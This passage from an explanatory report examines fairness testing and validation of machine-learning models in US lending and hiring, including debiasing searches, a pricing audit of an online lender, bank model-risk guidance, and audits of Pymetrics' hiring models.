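A search for less discriminatory alternatives can avoid this problem by making disparity part of what the training algorithm tries to minimise. The researchers' own method, joint optimisation, looks for the model with the lowest value of

prediction error + λ × group gap,

where λ sets how much the gap counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ increases, shifting weight from one late-payment measure to the other no longer pays, because it restores the gap. The algorithm has to lower both weights and rely more on features that predict default but differ less between the groups. Repeating the training with different values of λ produces a range of models for the lender to choose from.

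One vendor combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses disparities in the first and feeds the result back into the first model's training. Another vendor's software tried many combinations of features and training settings without using race, and left a compliance team to compare the results.

All three methods worked. The table gives approval rates at a 20% threshold, and the resulting impact ratios, for the XGBoost model and the fairest alternative from each method. Two of the vendors started from their own copies of the XGBoost model.

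| Model | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Fairest model, one method | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Fairest model, another method | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Fairest model, remaining method | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

The automated methods typically raised the impact ratio by about 0.10 but made the models less accurate, lowering the AUC by about 0.025. XGBoost models with a ratio of around 0.8 had an AUC of about 0.85, down from 0.871. One method found versions of the logistic regression with a ratio close to 1 but an AUC of 0.65, which few lenders would accept. No method did best on every fairness measure. The researchers suspect that each did best on the measure it was built to improve, so an auditor should check the chosen model on a different measure.

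It is still unclear how many of the extra approvals would end in default, because the published figures can't be right as described. Blattner and colleagues report that XGBoost wrongly approves 52% of minority applicants, but only 22% of minority applicants in the test data defaulted. Anyone choosing among these models would need the correct numbers, because loans that people can't repay harm the borrowers as well as the lender.

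US law bars lenders from treating applicants differently by race, and some lenders worry that using race in training breaks this rule even if the finished model doesn't take race as an input. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a common compromise in which compliance teams may use these methods to search for alternatives but the model's developers may not. It also notes that regulators had not said how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model.

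### When the applicants change

The researchers then tested the same models on applicants from areas with more Black and Hispanic households, which raised the minority share from 20% to 28%. Default rates rose from 22% to 34% for minority applicants and from 13% to 19% for white applicants. The models became less accurate, and disparities mostly grew. The simple models held up no better than the complex ones, though some lenders had told the researchers they would.

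Equalising the features that tools had identified as sources of disparity in the original data usually still raised the impact ratio more than equalising random features did. The exception was the large neural network, where equalising an identified feature raised the ratio by 0.10 and equalising a random one raised it by 0.12.

The fairer models from the automated searches kept most of their advantage on the new data, and a new search on that data brought little further improvement. Without race data, achieving the same gain in fairness lowered AUC by another 0.01 to 0.02. When the study used data from a different period, some tools identified features that accounted for much of the change in a model's predictions, while others did no better than chance. The credit records begin in 2009, after the financial crisis began, so they don't cover the start of a recession.

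### An audit of real loans

FinRegLab's models were never used to decide real applications. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined a US online lender whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They published the audit in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their main data are 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every monthly repayment and all the variables in the lender's risk model. That model uses neither race nor gender, so the auditors estimated gender from names and race from names and addresses.

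Their test compares a lender's returns on loans to different groups. If the lender judges risk accurately and prices loans to match, the returns should be about the same. A higher return from one group suggests that its members pay more than their risk warrants. The test uses the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent.

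Comparing default rates would be simpler but can mislead. Suppose a lender correctly estimates every applicant's risk of default and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved applicants have a risk of 2% in one group and 8% in another, the second group will default about four times as often, even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, and loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got cheaper loans, and women paid too much.

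Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gaps. The lender's policy of aiming for higher returns on riskier loans should have produced the opposite gaps, because its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. To test whether some groups might be better at shopping around, the auditors estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the gaps remained.

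The most likely cause is the risk model. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the auditors trained a substitute on the same variables. The substitute underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The lender's own interest rates showed a similar pattern. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

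The model would have passed a check that it excludes race and gender. It would also have passed a comparison of overall accuracy, since adding race and gender to the substitute model raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. But adding them brought predicted and actual default rates into line for every group. It would also have lowered approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. US law forbids lenders to use a model that includes race and gender, but it doesn't prevent an auditor from comparing predicted and actual default rates by estimated race and gender on held-out loans, which could reveal the gap before release.

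The audit covers one lender and tests only the pricing of loans the lender made, so it can't detect unfair refusals. The loans were also outstanding during the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' repayments more than others'. But Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, so this lender is probably not unusual.

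If so, their audit and the search for less discriminatory alternatives can lead to opposite changes to the model. The search narrows the gap in predicted risk between minority and white applicants to approve more minority applicants. If the model already underestimates the risk of Black borrowers, narrowing the gap would improve the impact ratio but make the predictions for those borrowers less accurate.

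## Model validation and fair lending review in US banks

At large US banks, the people who build a credit model aren't supposed to choose alone when two tests point to opposite changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking models in 2000. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued a fuller version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7.

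SR 11-7 attributes model risk to errors in a model and to the misuse of a sound one, as when a bank applies it to a new product or a new kind of customer that its builders never intended it for. Tests on held-out data can reveal errors but not misuse, because they don't show where the bank will use the model.

### Effective challenge

The central idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who know enough to find a model's limits and can get it changed. These reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date, for example, has little reason to look for faults. Under Microsoft's advice for its scorecard, the data scientist who wants approval also prepares the evidence, which is close to the opposite of effective challenge.

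The supervisors also warned banks not to rely on complaints from the staff who use a model, because people rarely question results that benefit them. For example, the head of a credit card business will object if a model refuses too many applicants, but might not if it approves too many in a good year.

The reviewers' main work is validation, which has three parts. They first examine the design by asking why the developers chose the model's features and method, whether the data resemble the bank's own customers, and how the model compares with alternatives.

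Validators then compare predictions with outcomes. The most demanding version is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers left out entirely. The Federal Reserve and OCC treat tests on held-out data as part of development and no substitute for back-testing. Held-out cases usually come from the same months as the training cases, so they reflect the same economy and lending rules. Most error rates in a toolkit's report come from these weaker tests. Back-testing is slow, however, because a credit card loan can take two years to go bad. In the meantime, banks can watch early warning signs, such as the share of new customers who miss their first payment.

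The last part is monitoring after release, which includes tracking how often staff override the model. If loan officers often overrule it and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs rebuilding. Validators also compare its results with another model's, though the two can agree and both be wrong.

Under SR 11-7, if validators find significant faults in a model, the bank should keep it out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the developers fix the faults. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may let a model skip the normal validation steps temporarily, with a deadline for finishing the work and limits on use in the meantime.

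### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with a shorter one. It appeared as SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Design review, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge all remain, but much else is looser:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
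| Banks covered | All, with simpler steps for small banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Validation before first use | Expected; if impossible, the bank records why and adds other controls | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first |
| Response to serious faults | Bar, tightly restrict or reject the model | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it |
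| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |

A bank that uses a model before validation is complete should still tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider controls, such as capping its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies don't define "urgent need", so a manager with a launch date to meet can probably claim one.

The new text ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business it affects. A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and watch for changes. That seems sensible, since a bank with hundreds of models can't examine them all equally closely. A model that approves credit cards would normally count as material.

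The biggest change is that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model in use therefore has to show that poor management of the model led to one of these outcomes. Banks still have a strong reason to validate credit models, because they lose money on bad loans. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

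SR 26-2 covers machine learning models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these excluded systems, including those that make credit decisions. The framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, to mean AI in general. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

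Smaller banks may deal more with state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published a list of questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request.

The agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. This definition covers the profit a bank loses when a model wrongly refuses good borrowers, but not the harm to those borrowers. The 2011 definition was broader, though its examples were also harms to the bank: losses, poor decisions and a damaged reputation. When the definition changed, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 credit scoring guidance for examiners, which had an appendix on compliance, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). A different team is mostly responsible for protecting applicants.

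### How fair lending teams test models

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. Lenders have long had to avoid basing decisions on these traits (disparate treatment) and using neutral criteria that disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate business need (disparate impact).

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe *The Fair Lending Model* as the first empirical account of how lenders do fair lending testing. They interviewed 35 people from dozens of organisations: 11 engineers, 7 lawyers, 7 regulators and 10 people from outside firms such as vendors. Some had worked on more than one side. The sample includes nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and people discussing their employer's compliance have reason to present it favourably.

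Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually starts by rating a model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects consumers. It then reviews the model's features. Some lenders keep a red list of features that no model may use, a yellow list of features that need further study, and a green list of features clearly connected to credit.

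Lenders also test the riskiest models for disparate impact. Outside mortgage lending, they usually estimate applicants' race, as FinRegLab's researchers did, and compare groups using impact ratios or the gap in average scores. One lender instead compares predicted default rates with each group's historical rate, and treats the model as low risk if it doesn't widen the existing difference. This comparison could reveal the kind of error Coots and colleagues found at an online lender. But a lender knows the default rates only of people it approved, and a fairer alternative may exist even when a model exactly reproduces an old disparity.

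If the test shows disparate impact, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described removing one feature at a time and retraining. Removing features worked poorly on complex models in the FinRegLab experiments. A few lenders train thousands of models and choose the fairest among those whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best.

### One model on its way to release

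This invented case shows how the two reviews fit together, using roles from SR 11-7 and the interviews. A bank's card business wants a new model to decide applications, and its developers have built one.

| Step | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | Model risk staff and the fair lending team | Highest level, because the model decides who gets a card |
| Features | Fair lending team | Two features on the red list must go |
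| Validation | Model risk staff, using the validators' findings | Approval with conditions |
| Fairer alternative | An executive in the card business | Keep the original model |

The validators back-test the model on accounts opened a year after the training data end. It predicts 800 defaults among 20,000 borrowers, and 820 occur. Among the 1,000 borrowers with less than two years of credit history, it predicts 50 defaults and 90 occur. If defaults are independent, chance alone should keep the number within about

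50 ± 1.96 × √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 50 ± 13.5,

or 36 to 64, about 95% of the time. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, which would make the range wider. But the prediction for all 20,000 borrowers was nearly right, so a recession is an unlikely explanation.

The model risk staff give the model conditional approval, for use only on applicants with at least two years of credit history, because it performed poorly on the others. Loan officers decide the remaining applications, and the developers have six months to fix the problem. The head of the card business, as the model's owner, is accountable for keeping to the limit on its use. If the model had failed for all groups of applicants, the staff should have rejected it.

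Meanwhile, the fair lending team measures an impact ratio of 0.74. It finds an alternative model with a ratio of 0.80, but the alternative has a KS of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the original. KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of defaulters a model flags and the share of good borrowers it flags. A KS of 0.50 could mean that the original model flags 70% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers. The alternative might flag 69% of defaulters and the same 20% of good borrowers.

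The fair lending team can recommend the alternative, but several people Black and colleagues interviewed said the business side decides. An executive can reject the alternative as too expensive and accept the legal risk. The bank then typically prepares a memo for regulators that describes the model, its features, its performance and the tests, and explains why the bank didn't adopt any fairer model it found.

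Model risk staff can formally restrict a model, while a fair lending team can only advise. The difference may be smaller in practice, because validators may often be overruled too. SR 11-7 described what banks should do, so it can't be compared directly with interviews in which people describe what banks do.

### Why lenders turn down fairer models

Lenders often tolerate almost no loss of performance in exchange for a smaller disparity. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative model with a KS of 0.49 if they had one with 0.50. Another said that modellers argue over AUC changes of 0.000001. With 1,000 defaulters and 9,000 good borrowers, AUC is based on 9 million pairs, so a change of that size means that nine pairs have switched order, which can happen when a single defaulter's score moves past those of nine good borrowers.

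The same lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% over time before they retrain it. One interviewee asked why lenders that tolerate such a loss should object to one that small when it reduces a disparity. The question is reasonable, although some decline over time is unavoidable, whereas a lender chooses whether to start with a weaker model. A lender that accepted no loss of performance would have rejected most of the fairer models from FinRegLab's automated searches, however much they improved the impact ratio.

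An executive can have a good reason to refuse an alternative model, since even a small loss of accuracy can cost millions of dollars on a large portfolio. But a memo based on a careful comparison can look much like one written to defend a decision the executive had already made. One interviewee, a former regulator, said that many institutions mainly want a "credible performance" of a search for alternatives.

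Legal concerns about using race in training also keep lenders from using better methods. Many lenders keep race data, and often the test results, from developers. This separation should make reviewers objective, but it can leave developers guessing at what to fix. One engineer described developers who learned they had to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis that showed what was wrong with it.

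Some lenders are relaxing this rule. At one, developers run the disparity tests themselves, but only after they have finished the best model they can build. Another lets developers query an automatic bias estimator without seeing anyone's race. It limits the number of runs because, with 150, developers could learn enough from the results to tune the model to the hidden data.

Some lenders took the lack of precise instructions from regulators as permission to experiment with new methods. Another lender often skips statistical tests on models that use ordinary credit data, partly because its staff don't know what they would change if they found a disparity. Several interviewees wanted the regulator to set a figure for how much performance loss is acceptable. That would make approvals more consistent, but lenders might also stop searching for fairer models once they reached it.

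### The role of examiners

Black and colleagues credit much of this work to supervision. A bank examiner can ask for the tests and tell the bank to correct what is missing without waiting for a complaint, whereas an employment regulator such as the EEOC acts mostly on complaints. A lawyer at one lender said that its team looks for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid lawsuits. Supervision also limits what lenders test. Because examiners have accepted it, lenders mostly test for disparities by race and sex, although the law protects other groups too.

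The explanation is plausible, and people in different roles gave it independently. An interviewee familiar with insurance, where regular bias testing seemed to be absent, said that insurers would test only if the law required it. But the study doesn't compare similar lenders with and without examinations, so it can't separate the effect of supervision from the effects of the law, the lenders' size or their long experience with credit scores.

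Events since the interviews may provide a better test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the credit law through Regulation B, which had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The bureau removed that standard effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Its examiners had already stopped using it, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

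The new rule doesn't settle what the statute means. The bureau reads it as excluding disparate impact, while Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found the opposite. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October to overturn the changes, according to an announcement from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A lender that drops its tests now could therefore face lawsuits over loans it makes today. If lenders searched for fairer models mainly because of examinations, though, many will probably search less, and a second round of interviews could show whether they do.

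### Evidence that validation works

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 cites a study showing that validation reduces losses or protects applicants. The agencies instead refer to supervisory experience and feedback from the industry. Black and colleagues collected no data on loans or borrowers, so their study can't show how many people got credit because of a fair lending review, though other researchers may have measured the effect. Fair lending examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check this.

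In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that a record of models changed because of validation can demonstrate the validators' influence. A bank could easily count these changes, but the count would show that managers listen to the validators, not that the changed models are better.

SR 11-7 also recommends that a bank adjusting a model run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. A bank could answer that question by doing this with the changes its validators demand, keeping the original version running without using it for decisions. For the hypothetical card model, the bank would record which applicants with short credit histories the original would have approved. The loan officers will approve some of the same people, and those applicants' repayments would show whether the original was as wrong about new applicants as in the back-test.

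## Pymetrics: hiring models that passed their audits

US employers have no equivalent of the bank examiner, so vendors mostly choose which checks to run on a hiring model before release. Pymetrics, a company founded in 2013 that screens job applicants for large employers, committed to not deploying any model that broke the four-fifths rule. Outside auditors confirmed in 2020 that the company's software applied this rule correctly. In 2026, other researchers published an analysis of its models' recommendations about real applicants and found that the results for dozens of jobs fell well short of the rule.

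### How the models score applicants

Companies that use Pymetrics have applicants play at least twelve short online games instead of having software read their CVs. The games record traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. In one, players pump up balloons that may burst.

A separate model scores the applicants for each kind of job. To build it, Pymetrics asks the client to have 50 to 100 of its best current employees play the same games. An algorithm then learns to distinguish these employees from a sample of past players chosen to represent the likely applicants. The model therefore scores applicants on how similarly they play to the firm's best employees, which may or may not indicate how well they would do the job. Applicants above the 50th percentile usually count as "recommended", and those above the 70th as "highly recommended".

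### The release gate

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describe how Pymetrics built and tested a model before it went live. A Pymetrics data scientist searched many combinations of game features for models that were accurate and had small gaps between groups, and then tested the best ones on a "bias set" of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their gender and race, with equal numbers from each group. A model had to meet the four-fifths rule at both the 50th and the 70th percentile.

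If no model met the standards for both accuracy and fairness, Pymetrics staff went back to the client to redefine the role or choose different employees as examples. If that didn't help, they abandoned the model. When a model passed, the data scientist filled in a checklist of more than 100 questions, copied the pass rates into it and explained any departure from the standard procedure. A second data scientist reviewed the checklist and the code before release.

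This is much stricter than Microsoft's scorecard, which shows a warning when a model misses a target and leaves the organisation to decide what to do. Pymetrics set its limit before building each model and didn't release models that failed. But the software didn't enforce this by itself, so a data scientist could have uploaded an untested model, and only the second reviewer could have stopped them.

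Pymetrics also published its test code in 2018 as a free toolkit called audit-AI, as InfoQ reported in *Pymetrics Open-Sources Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018). Pymetrics describes the toolkit in *audit-AI* as a way to measure and reduce discriminatory patterns in training data and predictions. The company's lead data scientist told VentureBeat, in *pymetrics open sources audit ai an algorithm bias detection tool*, that it could take the output of virtually any machine learning technique, including those used to score borrowers. The toolkit can't check whether the people in the test data resemble the people the model will be used to assess.

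### The Northeastern University audit

Pymetrics paid for the 2020 audit with a grant to Northeastern University, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. They published the contract and the budget, and could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed paper on the audit, lists four Pymetrics employees as co-authors and states that the company didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

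The auditors had unusually good access. They spent a day with Pymetrics staff, read internal manuals and examined the source code. They also received the working files for seven finished models, five of which Pymetrics had picked at random from the previous six months. They spent most of their time on the one model that came with all its data.

The auditors tried to trick the four-fifths check by feeding the software data that a dishonest client might supply, such as a set of model employees made up only of white men, or 50 plays of the games by one person presented as the results of 50 people. Each time, the search either found no model that met the four-fifths rule or produced one that did. The check should withstand this kind of manipulation, because the client supplies the training data but doesn't control the bias set. Nobody tested honest training data with an unsuitable bias set.

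The auditors also found that about a quarter of the players in the bias set had at least one missing value, and that Black players tended to have more. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median of all players, which could have hidden a real difference between groups. When the auditors deliberately removed values and tested seven ways to fill them in, the median was the least accurate. However, changing the method made little difference to the impact ratio, and the model passed with all seven at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

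Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to limits they had set out in advance. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black women. They didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, and their conclusions didn't cover models that Pymetrics had customised. Some clients asked for changes to the groups tested, or for a different fairness standard.

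The auditors also warned that they couldn't establish whether the bias set resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Pymetrics gave them reassuring figures, including that players came from 191 countries, and said that it retested models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors called this a reasonable safeguard but didn't audit it. Their audit therefore supports their conclusion that the process results in models that conform to the rule only for the bias set.

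### Four million real applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained Pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information from the paper but couldn't veto the findings. The researchers followed the company's advice in counting a score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation.

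When they pooled all the applications, the models passed:

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar result. But the US guidelines assess each job separately, because an applicant turned down for one job is not helped by a more lenient model for another. The company's written procedure also required staff to test each combination of position and location.

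An invented example with two jobs shows what pooling can hide:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 450 of 750 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 75 of 250 (30%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.88 |

The finance model recommends Black applicants half as often as white applicants, yet the vendor passes comfortably because three quarters of the applications are for the warehouse job. Pooling can also make fair models look unfair. Suppose the model for one job recommends 70% of every group and the model for another recommends 30% of every group. If 80% of white applicants but only 40% of Black applicants apply for the easier job, the pooled rates are 62% and 46%, and the ratio is 0.74.

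Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for each position with enough applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For two groups with recommendation rates s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants, the test calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the rate for both groups together, and requires z to be at least 1.96. The finance job has a z of 6.7. With ten applicants in each group and the same two rates, z would be only 1.3, and the position wouldn't count.

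Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms. The researchers limited these with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. It ranks the m results from smallest to largest p-value, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the first k results. On average, no more than about 5% of the differences it keeps should be due to chance.

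| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Group's members who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

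The share of people is higher than the share of applications because someone who applies for several jobs has several chances of encountering one of these models. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a news page by the same researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to such positions, but those figures are shares of applications.

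The last row of the table shows how far these positions were from passing. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications and would have needed 11,513 more recommendations to match the rate of the most recommended group, so their rate was, on average, 29 percentage points lower. If that group had a rate of 70%, the rate for Black applicants would be 41% and the ratio 0.59. For Asian applicants, the average gap was 25 points.

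The disparity was also concentrated in the 82 positions. If Black applicants for those positions had been recommended at the top group's rate, the pooled rate for Black applicants would have been about 60%, slightly above the white rate. The pooled result is probably closer to the invented example above, in which a fair model dilutes a bad one, because only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Stanford HAI instead explains it with an imaginary vendor that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this is roughly what they found.

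Results were much better for gender, with adverse impact against women in only 17 positions (1.75%) and against men in one. They were worse for groups defined by both race and gender, which the Northeastern auditors had agreed to leave out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 51% of the Black women in the data applied to at least one such position. Part of the difference may come from the method, since comparing each group with the best of many small groups tends to produce lower ratios.

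### From recommendations to jobs

The records show whom the models recommended but not whom the employers hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat an applicant without a recommendation as rejected. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters probably didn't read those from applicants the models hadn't recommended. But some clients divided the scores into three or five bands, and nobody outside those firms knows how the firms used the bands.

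The researchers also had no measure of job performance, so they can't say whether the models chose good employees or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Under US law, an employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary, so these results would justify an investigation but don't prove illegal discrimination. Many of the positions may not have been subject to US law, since London is the most common city in the data.

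Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because some employers didn't let Pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they leave out affected people who didn't report their race, as well as positions with too little data to test. That is reasonable, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if, for example, confident Black applicants were more willing to state their race than others. An internal Pymetrics study from 2020 found that racial groups were about equally willing to state their race, but that doesn't rule out a link between willingness and scores.

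### Why models that passed might fall short

Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why these models did worse on applicants than the gate required. Bana suggested to Smith that playing style may act as a proxy for race, and that the employees used as examples may not have been very diverse, but she stressed that the study has no causal evidence. Both suggestions could explain why a model favours one group, but not why the bias didn't show up in the bias set. A proxy for race should lower a group's pass rate in that set too.

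A better explanation is that the applicants differed from the bias set. Suppose a model recommends 70% of cautious players and 30% of the others, whatever their race:

| | Cautious players: white | Cautious players: Black | Recommended: white | Recommended: Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias set | 50% | 45% | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Applicants for one job | 75% | 35% | 60% | 44% | 0.73 |

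Both rows show the same model applied to different people. The two groups could easily differ in this way if, say, a bank recruited its white applicants mostly from finance courses and its Black applicants from a wider range of backgrounds. Pymetrics drew the bias set from people who had applied for all sorts of jobs. It matched them to the likely applicants by language, device and occasionally region, but this would not correct for how a particular employer recruits.

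The reuse of models makes this more likely. The records contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, so each model was used for about three positions on average, and 42 models were used for more than one employer. If Pymetrics tested a model once and then used it for three jobs, the applicants could have been quite different for each job.

Chance explains little of the shortfall. The uncorrected test flagged 136 of the 772 positions. If all the models had treated the groups equally, it would have flagged about 19 (one in 40), or somewhat more because it compares each group with the best-performing one. The significance test checks only whether the two rates differ, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8, so a few of the 82 positions may have a true ratio of, say, 0.85. The average gap was 29 points, so most of the affected applications probably weren't borderline.

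The gate's measurements were also uncertain. With about 2,000 people from each racial group in the bias set, a measured ratio of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.06. The true ratio is likely to be a little lower than the measured one, because Pymetrics apparently used the same bias set to search for fair models and to test the one it chose. These errors could turn a narrow pass into a narrow failure, but they are too small to account for a drop from 0.85 to 0.6.

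Different cut-offs could matter more, because a model can pass at one cut-off and fail at another when groups' scores are spread differently. But the researchers' cut-off of 0.5 seems to correspond to the 50th percentile, one of the two points at which Pymetrics tested its models. If it does, the models should have recommended about half of the applicants, provided the applicants resembled the population Pymetrics used to set the percentiles. The models recommended 58.2% on average across positions, which is another sign that the applicants differed from that population.

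Some of the 82 positions may never have gone through the standard pre-deployment check, but the records don't show how many. This could have happened if the client had asked for a different fairness test or if the model was older than the procedures the auditors saw.

The yearly retests should have caught models that did badly on real applicants, whatever the cause. Either they missed these positions, or Pymetrics found the problem and replaced the models after many people had already applied. Its checklists record each model's pass rates on the bias set. The company could compare these with the pass rates for applicants, which would settle much of this and show how well the gate predicts results in use. The published data are not enough to make that comparison or to tell how much worse the models would have been without a gate.

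Harver, which owns Pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and neither company seems to have published a reply since. The data agreement gave Pymetrics the right to start fixing any problems before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper mentions no such efforts. Pymetrics deserves credit for sharing its records. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and they want lawmakers to consider requiring access for researchers.

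### The same people, rejected repeatedly

An audit that tests one model at a time also can't detect how several models together affect the same applicant. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for any other client, so one bad session can count against that person at several employers.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, received no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

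Applying more widely would have helped applicants. The researchers had Pymetrics run 939 of them through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. In a simulation where people applied to a range of related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation under 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues see this as a possible effect of many employers relying on one vendor. They compare it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections by different companies were close to independent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who never share software will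 tend to reject some of the same people. Their study shows that rejections by different Pymetrics models are correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

### The four-fifths rule as a training target

Pymetrics used the four-fifths rule to search for models as well as to test them. Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that this is a poor use of the rule. Regulators devised it to decide which employers to investigate, based on the employers' actual applicants, and courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test of disparate impact. A developer who aims for a ratio of 0.8 has to guess who will apply, and a pass shows only that the model met the rule on the chosen data. A model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta, or in New York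 a few years later.

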